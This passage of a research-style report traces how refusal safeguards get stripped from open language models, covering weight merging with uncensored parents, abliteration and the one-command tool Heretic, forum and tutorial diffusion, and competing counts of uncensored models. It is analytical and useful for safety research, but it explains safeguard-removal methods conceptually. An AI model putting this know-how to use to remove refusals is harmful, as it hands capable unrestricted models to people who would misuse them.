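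In a simplified model with only two parameters, the first sets how strongly the model reacts to a harmful request, and the second sets how well it tells stories. The model refuses if the first value is above 2.5. Model A has the values (4, 1), so it refuses reliably but tells dull stories. Model B has (0, 3). Merging them with equal weight (α = 0.5) gives (2, 2). The merged model tells better stories than A but no longer refuses, even though its first value is still half of A's. Raising A's weight to 70% (α = 0.7) gives (2.8, 1.6), so the merged model refuses again. In a real model, refusal depends on many weights and the threshold varies by request, so a merged model may well refuse some harmful requests and answer others.

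Averaging two models takes little computation. For two eight-billion-parameter models, it takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 24 billion operations. A model of that size needs about 16 billion operations to write a single token, so the merge takes about as much arithmetic as writing a word or two. The computer spends most of its time reading and writing files, and it doesn't need a graphics card. The merge needs no training examples because the model isn't learning anything. More elaborate methods, such as those that discard conflicting changes before combining the rest, take more computation but still involve no training.

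### What the toolkits took over

Lin and colleagues identified 744 uncensored models on Hugging Face that people had made with 14 different merging methods. The descriptions of 583 of them, or 78 percent, name a publicly available toolkit. Of these, 538 name MergeKit, a general-purpose program that offers 15 merging methods, and another 42 name its derivative LazyMergeKit. The user chooses which models to merge, the method and how much each model contributes, and the software matches up the weights, combines them and saves the result.

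Only 28 percent of the fine-tuned models in the same study have descriptions that credit a public tool. Merging may have depended more on toolkits than fine-tuning did, but the gap could also exist because some software fills in the description for its users.

Of the seven tasks, merging removes the need for data and makes altering the weights almost trivial. A person who merges models doesn't have to know why a model refuses or what it would learn from a given set of examples. Choosing models becomes harder, though, because the maker needs at least two and they have to be compatible. The maker also has to check the result. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, merging works much less well on models that are already quantized, so makers generally start from the large original files and convert the result at the end.

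A merge also needs a parent that doesn't refuse, which somebody else has usually already made. All 744 merges that Lin and colleagues counted had at least one uncensored parent. One of them joined two uncensored models to a third chosen for its reasoning. Another combined six models, two of them uncensored, in three successive stages to produce a model for role-play and storytelling. Merging therefore helped people with modest skills turn existing uncensored models into more capable or more specialised ones, but it did little to help anyone make the first uncensored version of a new model.

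### How a merge loses its refusals by accident

A merge can lose safeguards even if its maker never thinks about them. Suppose A and B come from the same base model, and write each as that base plus whatever later training changed. Then A = base + s + a, where s is the change that taught A to refuse and a is everything else it learned, while B = base + b. Their equal average is

base + s/2 + a/2 + b/2

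Half of the safety training is lost because B never had any. B could be a base model or an early hobbyist chatbot trained on few refusals, as well as a model that somebody uncensored on purpose.

The loss carries over to later generations. If someone merges the result in equal parts with another model that lacks s, a quarter of the safety training remains, and after another such merge an eighth. Fine-tuning a descendant on ordinary material won't restore the refusals unless that material includes examples of them. If both parents carry the same s, however, the average keeps all of it. Real networks don't respond to weight changes this proportionally, but this simplified account fits most of the experiments.

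In their 2024 paper *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods. They found that the merged models inherited a parent model's misalignment along with its expertise.

Merged models seem much safer when all their parents refuse harmful requests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) took five task-specific models that had inherited their safety training from aligned base models and merged them in all ten possible pairs. The merged models complied with almost none of a standard set of harmful requests. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed that an attacker can deliberately build models that refuse on their own but stop refusing once merged. Because this requires sabotage, it is weak evidence about ordinary merges.

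*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examined merges in which one parent is a base model. For Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers mixed the instruction-tuned version with the base version in proportions from 10 to 90 percent. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the base model's share grew, and levelled off near the base models' own scores of roughly 43 to 60 percent. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62 percent.

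The paper calls the base model a "Safety Floor" and argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. This is persuasive about what the merged model knows, but it doesn't account for how useful the model is, since base models often fail to answer a request at all. A merge that keeps most of the ability to follow instructions but loses some of the refusals could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than either parent, and neither test measures this.

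### How real merges compared with their parents

Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to 12 randomly chosen merged uncensored models and their parent models. The merged models answered 65.8 percent of the requests without using a typical refusal phrase, and the parents answered 62.5 percent. With only 12 merged models, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The parents' figure is more informative. The models that people later fine-tuned or abliterated had originally answered only 21 and 13 percent of the requests, respectively. Fine-tuning and abliteration removed working safeguards, while merging mostly passed on an earlier removal.

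One of the 12 merges fell between its two parents in how many of the 55 requests it answered. The first parent answered 47, the second 26 and the merge 32. The merge was nearer the more cautious parent, so merging in a less cautious model doesn't always remove all of the safeguards. But an AI grader that rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5 gave the merge 4.65, almost the same as the less cautious parent's 4.69 and well above the other's 3.83. The merge may have refused more often than its less cautious parent but been just as harmful when it did answer, or the search for refusal phrases may have miscounted some replies.

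The most compliant of the 20 altered models that Sokhansanj tested for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was a merge, and it refused less often than one of its parent models. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that merging can make an uncensored model less safe. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only one parent, and another may have been more compliant than the merge. The article also attributes the model's behaviour to both abliteration and merging, so the test cannot separate their effects.

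Merges make up a small share of uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found 744, about 6 percent of the uncensored models they identified up to July 2025. 10a Labs, using a different definition and period, counted 547 merges among 12,360 repositories connected with safeguard removal, or 4.4 percent.

Slight evidence suggests that merging was most popular early on. 10a Labs notes that merges most commonly involve Llama and Mistral models, even though its figures imply roughly three times as many repositories based on Qwen as on Mistral. This could be because many of the merges date from before Qwen became a popular starting point, but 10a Labs gives no yearly count of merges to confirm it.

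### Merging that preserves refusals

Researchers have also used merging to keep or restore safeguards. Hammoud and colleagues proposed including safety examples when the software works out how to combine the parents, so that it preserves refusal along with their other skills. This makes merging less convenient, since somebody has to provide the examples.

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) start with a model that has lost some of its safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning. Their method checks each layer and mixes in the corresponding layer of a safety-aligned model only where the fine-tuned one has drifted from safe behaviour. It leaves the other layers unchanged, which protects what the model learned from fine-tuning. They tested the method on seven-billion-parameter chat models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 2 families and report that it preserves safety while maintaining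 performance on the new task.

Such methods help a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service and wants it to keep refusing harmful requests, but they don't stop a model maker who doesn't want refusals. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the arithmetic used to add safety training to a model can subtract it just as well.

The survey reports that cautious merging may leave safety problems in place, while aggressive attempts to subtract an unwanted trait often make the model less fluent and worse at its tasks. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covered sixteen models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and three popular merging methods, and found that a merged model's text could deteriorate even when its overall performance appeared to improve. The toolkits simplify merging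 but not checking the result, so a hobbyist who judges a merge by its benchmark score could easily miss this deterioration.

### Family records and where they break

A merged model can inherit missing safeguards from any of its ancestors, so a cautious downloader would want to know its lineage. Hugging Face records part of it. An uploader can tag a new model with its parent's name and say whether it is a fine-tune, a quantized copy, a merge or an adapter (a small add-on such as those made by low-rank adaptation).

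Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw the family trees of models on the site, which then hosted 1.86 million. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants in a tree spanning five generations. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative. A merged model has several parents, so it doesn't fit into a simple tree, and the researchers left merges out when they studied how traits pass from parent to child.

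A model's lineage can reveal a missing safeguard that nobody mentions. Lin and colleagues describe a model whose page had no information about whether it refused requests, but listed its training dataset, a known collection of harmful material. When they tested the model, it answered 51 of 55 harmful requests.

Their software applied the same reasoning on a large scale, judging each model partly by its relatives. It agreed with human labels on about 99 percent of the models in a test set, while a simple search for words such as "uncensored" agreed on 74 percent. The test set included only models whose status people could establish from directories, tags or descriptions, so the software probably does worse on poorly documented ones. Lin and colleagues attribute some of its errors to models with neither a description nor any recorded relatives.

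Such models are common, since uploaders don't have to document their work. 10a Labs could not identify the origin of the base model for 777 of its 12,360 repositories, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that the family of some uncensored models is concealed. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of all models on Hugging Face have no description page. Models with no recorded relatives lack one far more often, so when the tags are missing, there is often no text to help identify the family either.

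Even complete records tend to get shorter with each generation. On average, a parent model's description is about twice as long as its child's. Licences carry legal obligations, yet in 15 percent of the parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, the child's licence differed from the parent's. They found that licences generally drifted from restrictive to permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. A warning that an earlier model had lost its refusals has less legal force than a licence, and is probably at least as easy to drop.

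Merges make these gaps worse because they have more ancestors. Suppose uploaders record 90 percent of all links between parent and child models (an invented figure) and omit the rest at random. If one person fine-tunes a model and another fine-tunes the result, there are two links, and the chance that both are recorded is 81 percent. A merge of two merges has two parents and four grandparents, which makes six links, and the chance that all six are recorded is only about 53 percent. One missing link can hide the only ancestor that didn't refuse, and then people have to test the merge because they can't tell from the records whether it is likely to refuse.

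## 2023 to 2026: forums, written tutorials and video guides

Checking a merged model takes judgement, which the merging toolkits didn't provide. Hobbyists could turn to guides, question threads and videos, but these teach only what people can explain or demonstrate.

### Written and unwritten knowledge

Sociologists of science have studied this problem in laboratories and weapons programmes. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be "formulated in words or symbols", so people can copy it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and people learn it through practice or from someone who already has it.

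That definition covers knowledge nobody has written down yet as well as knowledge nobody could write down. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of information about centrifuges but lost a number of them before discovering that traces of sweat, left by technicians who assembled the parts with bare hands, had unbalanced the machines. One sentence in a manual would have been enough to warn them. Cyclotrons, the early particle accelerators, were harder to learn to build from written instructions. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the Berkeley group that invented them published many papers, yet other laboratories often couldn't build one without a Berkeley student's help.

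Dennis also shows that the boundary moves. PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands", but laboratories could later buy a machine to do it. Dennis expects a weapons programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but probably not to stop.

A similar lack of practice should delay a person removing safeguards much less. A failed attempt takes some hours and perhaps some rented computing power, so people can learn by trial and error. Unlike a cyclotron, the finished model can also be shared online, so people who download it don't need the practice.

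Written instructions could teach makers most of what they needed to alter the weights, convert the file and run the model. An author could list the steps in order, the compatible software versions and the memory each model needed. Choosing training data and checking the result relied more on practice. Makers needed experience to predict what a model would learn from a few hundred conversations, or to notice that a model that no longer refused requests had also become less capable.

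Few makers had much of that experience, since most published only one uncensored model. By 10a Labs' count, 22 makers produced 31 percent of all original uncensored models, or about 49 each, so a small group probably had much of the judgement that comes from practice.

### What guides, questions and replies pass on

A written guide usually records how its author got something to work, so a reader with the same model and software can repeat the steps without understanding them. The guide omits anything the author did without noticing, and like a script, it may fail on a different machine or after a software update. The reader then has to find the cause, which the guide may not explain.

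In a question thread, someone describes an error and a more experienced person suggests which of many possible causes is likely. This is closer to practised judgement than what a guide offers. Other people with the same error can later search for the answer, so each solved problem puts a little tacit knowledge into writing.

Alam and colleagues found that many problems raised on Stack Overflow stayed unsolved. *When Models Meet Users* found that about a fifth of the fine-tuning threads on Hugging Face's discussion pages asked for help with the process itself, and concluded that practical guidance was often lacking. Methods that train only a small part of the model still caused compatibility and performance problems. These threads concern ordinary fine-tuning, such as teaching a Llama model Korean. They probably also make fine-tuning look harder than it was, since people who found a guide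 that worked had little reason to post.

Some forum replies recommend a tool instead of explaining a method, which can reduce the need for a guide. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended an automated removal tool.

Language models may also make some unwritten knowledge easier to share. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that these models can infer tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and put it into words for novices, which would be useful in an AI tutor.

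### From a research paper to six scripts

Abliteration shows how quickly written knowledge can spread. The forum post *What does abliteration actually cost* describes how, in 2024, researchers published the finding behind the method, a programmer turned it into a code library, and somebody else wrote a guide. Lin and colleagues' study cites one such guide dated early June 2024, the month the researchers posted their paper. Someone working from the paper had to understand the mathematics, while someone using the library mainly had to know how to program. With the guide, they only had to follow instructions and cope when the instructions failed.

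Lin and colleagues identified 548 abliterated models. The descriptions of 180 of these models credit a script, but they name only six scripts in total. All six were on public websites. At least two were notebooks, which can hold explanations alongside runnable code, so the tutorial and the software were sometimes the same document.

This is good but incomplete evidence that a few written sources were widely used. No script is credited for the other 368 models, whose makers may have used the same six scripts, other people's code or their own. 10a Labs similarly found no sign of the technique used for 21 percent of original uncensored models. It identified a further 17 percent as abliterated but could not name the tool.

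The 180 models also came from fewer than 180 people if some people published more than one. 10a Labs reports that people who used one common programming library for abliteration published an average of 3.5 models each. At that rate, about 50 people would have made the 180 models, and each script would have had eight or nine users on average. This is a rough guess, because the two studies cover different periods and the 3.5 average may not apply to users of these scripts.

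Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab. Like 10a Labs, which made a similar claim, he overlooks people who started from somebody else's script. They may still have needed to adapt it to work on a new model family, but a little programming experience or help from a stranger would have helped a lot with that.

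### What the underground forums contained

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums, Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums, where earlier research had found advertisements for malicious AI applications. They extracted 1,124 keywords from the names of uncensored models and collected 16,106 matching listings. They then filtered these with 145 terms related to language models and checked what remained by hand, which left 32 listings about uncensored models.

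Twenty of the 32 listings (62.5 percent) promoted applications, including paid criminal services. In the other 12, people with experience of language models advised others on building their own applications instead of using commercial ones. Together, the 32 listings mention 61 uncensored models, and the people giving advice recommended 60. One user shared code for a self-hosted chatbot and explained which existing models to use with it.

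Lin and colleagues describe advice that was mainly about using models somebody else had already altered. It helped readers choose a model, run it and give it an interface, but they didn't have to learn how to remove a safeguard. Such a guide could save them a subscription fee.

Thirty-two listings are very few to draw conclusions from. They make up 0.2 percent of the 16,106 listings returned by a keyword search, many of which probably matched by accident because names such as Dolphin and Capybara are also ordinary words. The 0.2 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of forum discussion devoted to uncensored models. Even if the 32 were a random sample of relevant listings, the true share of advertisements could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 77 percent.

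The search could also have missed many relevant posts. A post that recommends "any uncensored model" contains no model name, and a person explaining how to alter an ordinary model might name only the ordinary one. Other posts may use nicknames or link to a guide elsewhere, and the search couldn't cover private messages. Sellers also have a reason to hide which models they use. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play service that renamed its two uncensored models, apparently so that customers wouldn't know the models were freely available. The 32 listings are therefore best read as a minimum.

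A much larger study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, spanning over 15 years. It found that generative AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier to cybercrime. People with little skill got less out of AI coding assistants than out of the ready-made scripts that cybercriminals had long shared. Newcomers may likewise prefer a ready-made uncensored model to instructions for making one, but the study covers cybercrime in general and doesn't test that.

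Hughes and colleagues also argue that people overstate the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors, because newcomers value the company and identity a forum offers as much as the knowledge. If so, a guide posted on its own may reach fewer people than its availability suggests. The argument seems weaker for a hobbyist who wants a private chatbot at home and doesn't want to join a forum. Hughes and colleagues call their results initial, and findings about how much beginners gain from coding assistants could soon be out of date.

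### Open forums, chat servers and videos

Hobbyists could learn in far busier places than those 32 listings, including r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and customise open models on their own machines. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments that industry practitioners, enthusiasts and casual users wrote there between March 2023 and January 2025. They sorted the posts by topic with software and then analysed 134 of them closely.

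Forum members wanted open models for privacy, reliability and experimentation, and to get around what they saw as prescriptive censorship. The steep learning curve, which the study links to fragmented software, put people off. Members shared datasets, programs for running models and ways of testing them, so the forum passed on finished tools as well as advice. In the sampled threads, the typical commenter wrote a single comment, while a small core wrote many. This could mean that a few regulars were helping many visitors, though a heated argument can produce the same pattern.

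The sample is less suited to showing how members taught each other. Lee, Howison and colleagues chose the posts with the most comments in each topic, and the sampled threads averaged about 119 comments, compared with roughly 14 in the whole collection. They also left out posts about operating-system troubleshooting and particular consumer hardware. These exclusions made sense for a study of what openness means to people, but they removed many of the threads where a beginner might have got a model working.

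Counter-terrorism researchers have collected more data on the models than on how people learn to make them. NCITE (2026), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, reported in September that more than 5,000 abliterated models existed, up from none in 2023. That count does not show how many of their makers learned from a guide.

The centre also demonstrated uncensored models to members of Congress. NCITE (2026) reported that after the first session, in April, Representative Andrew Ogles called most of the tools "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". Much like customers of a hosted service, the politicians typed questions into models that researchers had set up, so their experience shows how easy a prepared model is to use. To find out how much a tutorial helps, researchers could give a guide to one group of beginners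 but not to another, and compare how many in each group end up with a working model.

None of these datasets covers video guides. Lin and colleagues, like 10a Labs, concentrated on model hubs, code repositories and applications; Hughes and colleagues used posts from the cybercrime underground; and Lee, Howison and colleagues studied a single Reddit forum. None of them examined hobbyist chat servers as a source of instruction either. Lin and colleagues did read one role-play service's server on Discord, a chat platform, but they did so to find the names of its models and look for paying members.

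Videos could plausibly teach some things that written guides leave out. Viewers see how long a step normally takes and what a good result looks like, even if the presenter never mentions either. For example, a film of a competent centrifuge workshop would have shown the workers wearing gloves. But viewers can't ask a recording questions, and it goes out of date whenever the software's screens change. View counts would be a poor measure of a tutorial's influence, since many viewers never try the task.

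## 2024 to 2026: automated tools and the growth in producers

People who followed a guide or video still had to remove a model's safeguards themselves. From late 2025, software could do most of that work, at least for people who chose abliteration over fine-tuning.

### From a research finding to one command

The method came out of basic research, not an effort to produce uncensored models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that whether a chat model refuses a request depends on a small part of its internal workings. According to the team's informal account of the project, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the researchers first tried to trace the mechanism behind refusal in detail. They got only a rough outline, so they switched to a more abstract approach.

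Hobbyists turned the finding into scripts within months, but users still had to get the scripts running and sometimes adapt them. In November 2025 the German developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, an open-source program that automates abliteration. According to 10a Labs, the user only has to run a single command, and NPR reports that the process can take as little as a few minutes. The user still has to pick a model, find a computer that can hold it, and judge the result.

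Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 was enough. That is plausible only for small models, but many people wanted small models. In 10a Labs' data, 41 percent of entries were models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that they outnumbered models altered in other ways. The 2026 figure probably includes repackaged copies, since 10a Labs had counted only 3,471 altered models of all kinds, excluding repackaged copies, by early March.

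### The before-and-after comparison

10a Labs compared how many original uncensored models people published before and after Heretic appeared. Its figures are below, along with totals and monthly arrivals calculated from them.

| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 22 months | 4.5 months |
| Originals per month | about 89 | about 338 |
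| Originals in total | about 1,958 | about 1,521 |
| Accounts publishing their first original | roughly 640 | at least 415 |
| Such accounts per month | about 29 | about 92 |

The monthly rates imply 1,958 + 1,521 = 3,479 originals, eight more than the 3,471 that 10a Labs reports, and rounding easily explains the difference. The second period looks slightly too long, however. November, December and the 2.3 months of 2026 that the survey covered add up to 4.3 months, which would raise the later rate to about 352 a month.

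According to 10a Labs, Heretic expanded the producer base from roughly 640 accounts to over 1,055. These figures are running totals of every account that had published an original, so they could only rise. The rate at which new accounts appeared is more informative. It roughly tripled, while the monthly output of models almost quadrupled.

### How much of the rise Heretic explains

Heretic's share of production is weak evidence of its effect. The share rose from zero in October to 55.5 percent in November, but any new tool starts from zero, and its first users might have switched from something else.

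Total output is a better test of whether people were mostly switching tools. The November share corresponds to 132 models, which implies about 238 originals that month, including 106 with no link to Heretic. Those 106 exceed the earlier monthly average of 89. If people had mostly been switching, the number made in other ways should have fallen, so the tool seems to have added models that nobody would otherwise have made. However, output may have grown during the 22 months covered by that average. If it had already reached 150 a month by October, for example, a fall to 106 would mean that quite a few people had switched.

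Heretic accounts for less of the growth that followed. From December to early March, producers must have published about 370 originals a month. If Heretic's share was 54 percent throughout, as 10a Labs reports for early 2026, then about 170 a month were made with other methods, nearly twice the old average for all methods combined. Over the full 4.5 months, models attributed to Heretic make up roughly three quarters of the increase.

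New base models could explain some of the rest. Sokhansanj found that the number of uncensored models tended to jump after major releases, and a strong new model that winter would have attracted people even without an automated tool. But one account used Heretic on 72 families of base models in 79 days. Developers are very unlikely to have released that many new families in that time, so the account was almost certainly working through older models as well.

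The mix of base models also changed little. 10a Labs found that the Chinese-origin share of new repositories stayed between 43 and 51 percent after the second quarter of 2025. A single very popular release would probably have shifted that share. Counting only altered versions of models that were already available in October 2025 would show whether new releases were the main reason for the November rise. If that count also jumped in November, they were not, and part of the rise may have been temporary, because the supply of older models left to alter eventually runs out.

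Models made with Heretic are also unusually easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, lists "heretic" alongside "abliterated" and "uncensored" as a tag on models without safeguards. 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword and had an AI model classify the results, without measuring how often it was wrong. This method would probably count a model named after a well-known removal tool, but it might have missed a 2024 model with an invented name and no description.

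Deleted models could add to this bias, since older models have had more time to be deleted. Both effects would make the earlier rate look too low. But they could explain the whole rise only if they hid about three of every four originals published before November 2025, which seems very unlikely.

Missing labels could make this estimate of Heretic's share too low. About 38 percent of all originals, or 1,300 models, aren't attributed to a specific tool. Those published before November 2025 can't have been made with Heretic, but later ones could have been. If 38 percent of the originals from early 2026 also lacked an attribution, and all of them were made with Heretic, its share would be 92 percent instead of 54. The estimate could also be too high, because some uploaders may use "heretic" to mean uncensored, whichever tool they used.

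Heretic therefore probably caused more than half of the increase in repositories. It is less certain that people gained as much choice, because 10a Labs counts repositories, not distinct sets of weights. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, an analysis by an open-source project that compares abliterated models, covers 23 altered versions of a single small Google model. Someone who wants that model without refusals needs one good version, and the other 22 help only if the first few are poor or if the versions differ in a way that matters to the user.

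The number of repackaged copies is a rough measure of whether people wanted the additional models. Uploads of all kinds peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. If 338 of those were originals, there were 1.6 to 2.2 copies and merges for each original, compared with 2.4 copies alone over the whole period. Redistributors may have found fewer of the new models worth converting, though some copies of recent originals had probably not yet appeared when the survey ended. Growth in applications had begun to accelerate months before Heretic's release, so the surge did not start it.

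### Who the new producers were

10a Labs' averages suggest that Heretic does not account for all the new producers. If the tool made 54 percent of the 1,521 later originals, that is about 820 models. At an average of 4.6 models per user, it would have had about 180 users. At least 415 accounts published their first original in the same months. Even if every Heretic user was a newcomer, more than half of the newcomers were using something else, or using Heretic without mentioning it.

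This estimate could be too low. If the average of 4.6 includes models that Heretic users made by other methods, there were more than 180 Heretic users. These figures count accounts, and one person can open several. But unlabelled use would have to be very common for Heretic to account for nearly all 415 newcomers, so other causes probably brought in many of them. General interest in local AI was growing, and the older scripts and fine-tuning frameworks were still available.

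People who used Heretic were more likely to publish a second model than those who used fine-tuning methods. Only 48.7 percent of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of fine-tuners. The true gap may well be larger, because Heretic's users had at most four and a half months to publish a second model, and those who started in late February had hardly any time, while many fine-tuners had more than a year.

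10a Labs calls stopping after one model "abandonment", but someone who wanted only one private chatbot had no reason to make another. It also treats the lower rate as a sign that the supply of models had become more durable. That seems right, but the rate is weak evidence about skill. If almost half of Heretic's users made one model each and the average was 4.6, the others must have made about eight each. Making an eighth model by fine-tuning may require choosing data and fixing errors again, whereas making an eighth with Heretic probably took another evening of computer time but no more skill than the first.

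A fairly small group may have made most of the first wave of models produced with Heretic. Alice's research, cited by NPR, found that Heretic became more popular on GitHub from February 2026, about three months after it came to account for more than half of the uncensored models produced each month. 10a Labs' survey ended in early March, so it covers little of what the later users did.

### The developer's case and the objections

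Weidmann defended Heretic partly by telling Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann also compared AI to a search engine in an interview with NPR, and said that criminals use it because it is a tool, like anything else they use.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the counter-terrorism research centre NCITE, told NPR he worried less about the information than about the way some abliterated models encouraged users, for instance by congratulating them on the idea of building a bomb. A search engine doesn't do that, and an isolated person might find the encouragement harder to resist than a list of links. This is a good objection to the phrase "answering machine", but a weaker argument for safeguards, since parents have accused mainstream chatbots, with their refusals in place, of encouraging children to harm themselves.

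Like Eric Hartford in 2023, Weidmann also objected to a few companies deciding what a model may say, and feared that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". The premise is plausible, because a company that trains a model can easily keep a version that never refuses. But the argument is stronger for some refusals than for others. A small security firm whose model won't discuss software flaws is at a real disadvantage to a large laboratory. Instructions for explosives, however, don't give ordinary citizens any power they should want, and a tool that suppresses refusal in general removes both kinds of refusal at once.

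Some people who worry about altered models accept part of this case. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals as legitimate uses, and Hunter suggested that police might simulate terrorist attacks. But these are jobs for professionals, and a developer could in principle give them a less restricted model without releasing it to everyone. Weidmann would presumably have replied that somebody then has to decide who counts as a professional, which raises the original complaint that a small group makes the rules.

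Security specialists mainly worry about how many people can now get a capable model without safeguards. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were almost as good as the best closed ones, so "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent". Kurtz sells protection against attackers and has a commercial reason to sound alarmed, but he may still be right. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey conceded to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but said that offering the modified models to everybody was a different matter.

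Heretic reduces that difference. Before Heretic, a person without much technical knowledge depended on somebody else's upload or on a script they might not be able to repair. Now they can make a replacement from the developer's official release, as long as their computer can handle the model. Weidmann was also working to keep the tool available in case sites such as Hugging Face removed abliterated models.

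Andy Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." The finding was useful to people studying how models work, and it would have been hard to explain what produces refusal without also revealing how to suppress it. Hobbyists had already been making uncensored models by fine-tuning, but that required someone to choose the data. Abliteration gave Weidmann a method that software could carry out without this step.

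## 2025 to 2026: how many uncensored models there are

Heretic brought in many new producers, but the total number of uncensored models is harder to establish than the monthly surge. Three studies reported totals, but they counted different things over different periods. Lin and colleagues reported 11,598 on Hugging Face in August 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported 8,608 in October, and 10a Labs reported 12,360 in September 2026. Read as a series, these figures would mean that a quarter of all uncensored models disappeared in the ten weeks between the first two data collections and that the number then grew by 44 percent, which almost certainly didn't happen.

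### How each study counted

Lin and colleagues counted any language model without adequate safeguards, including models that never had any. They assembled 17,104 candidates and found 15,732 of them by searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). The others came from a directory of uncensored models, web applications that seemed to use an uncensored model, and searches for 41 well-known model names.

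To sort the candidates, they drew a network in which every model or dataset is a point, and a line joins two points if somebody made one from the other. Software turned each point's description and recorded parentage into a list of numbers. A neural network then recalculated the list for each point v from the lists of its relatives:

new list for v = sum over relatives u of α(v, u) × W × (list for u)

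W is a table of numbers that the network learns during training. α(v, u) is the weight the network gives to relative u when classifying v, and the weights for each point add up to 1. A final step converts the new list into a probability that v is uncensored. The software labeled 68 percent of the candidates uncensored.

The software matched human labels almost perfectly on a test set, but the test was probably easier than the real task. All the models with safeguards in that set came from companies, non-profits and similar organisations. The software could have done well partly by telling institutions from hobbyists, which wouldn't help it correctly label a hobbyist's model that still refuses. It also mislabelled one of Meta's own small models, whose description includes a warning about unpredictable output.

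Lin and colleagues also tested 84 of the models they had labelled uncensored with harmful requests, and concluded that every label was correct. Only 48 of the 84 were a random sample, 12 for each of four ways of making a model. The other 36 were parents of sampled models. Compressed copies make up three quarters of the total, but the random sample included only 12 of the 8,647. If the software had mislabelled 22 percent of these copies, or about 1,900 models, a random sample of 12 would still have contained no mislabelled copies about one time in 20.

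*Uncensored AI in the Wild* had no such sorting step. A program searched model names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms, then discarded models that don't generate text, such as speech recognisers, but kept doubtful cases. Sokhansanj tested whether 20 of the remaining models still refused requests, but nobody checked the others.

Two of the 18 terms were spellings of "role-play". Including them made some sense, since the descriptions or tags of about 30 percent of Lin and colleagues' models mention sexual or similarly explicit role-play. But a model trained to play a detective may keep all its safeguards. Other terms, such as "unsafe" and "jailbreak", can appear in the description of a model built to resist misuse. The program stored the results for each term separately, so anyone with the data could recount without the role-play terms.

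10a Labs searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 accounts known to be prolific. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 read the information on each and rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. If *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had a similar share of irrelevant results, its total would fall from 8,608 to about 6,000, but its search terms were different, so the true share could be higher or lower.

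10a Labs didn't compare GPT-5's decisions with human ones. The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who gave Llama 3.3, an older and weaker model than GPT-5, the description of each model in their test set. Its answers matched the human labels 85 percent of the time. GPT-5 presumably did better, but an error rate of even 5 percent would affect nearly 900 of the 17,727 candidates.

Two counts in the press cover narrower groups. In May 2026, NPR reported more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, but didn't say how it got the figure. NCITE put the number at more than 5,000 that September. In the newest count, Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026.

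| Count | Total | What it includes | Period | Method | Check on accuracy | Repackaged copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including unaltered base models | Online by 1 July 2025 | Searches, then inference from descriptions and relatives | Labelled test set; 84 models prompted | 75% |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | Text-generating models that match a search term | Online by 9 September 2025 | Searches only | 20 models prompted | Roughly half |
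| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Altered models, copies, merges and 178 datasets | Published January 2024 to early March 2026 | Searches and 15 full accounts, then sorting by GPT-5 | None | 66% |
| NPR | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models | May 2026 | – | – | – |
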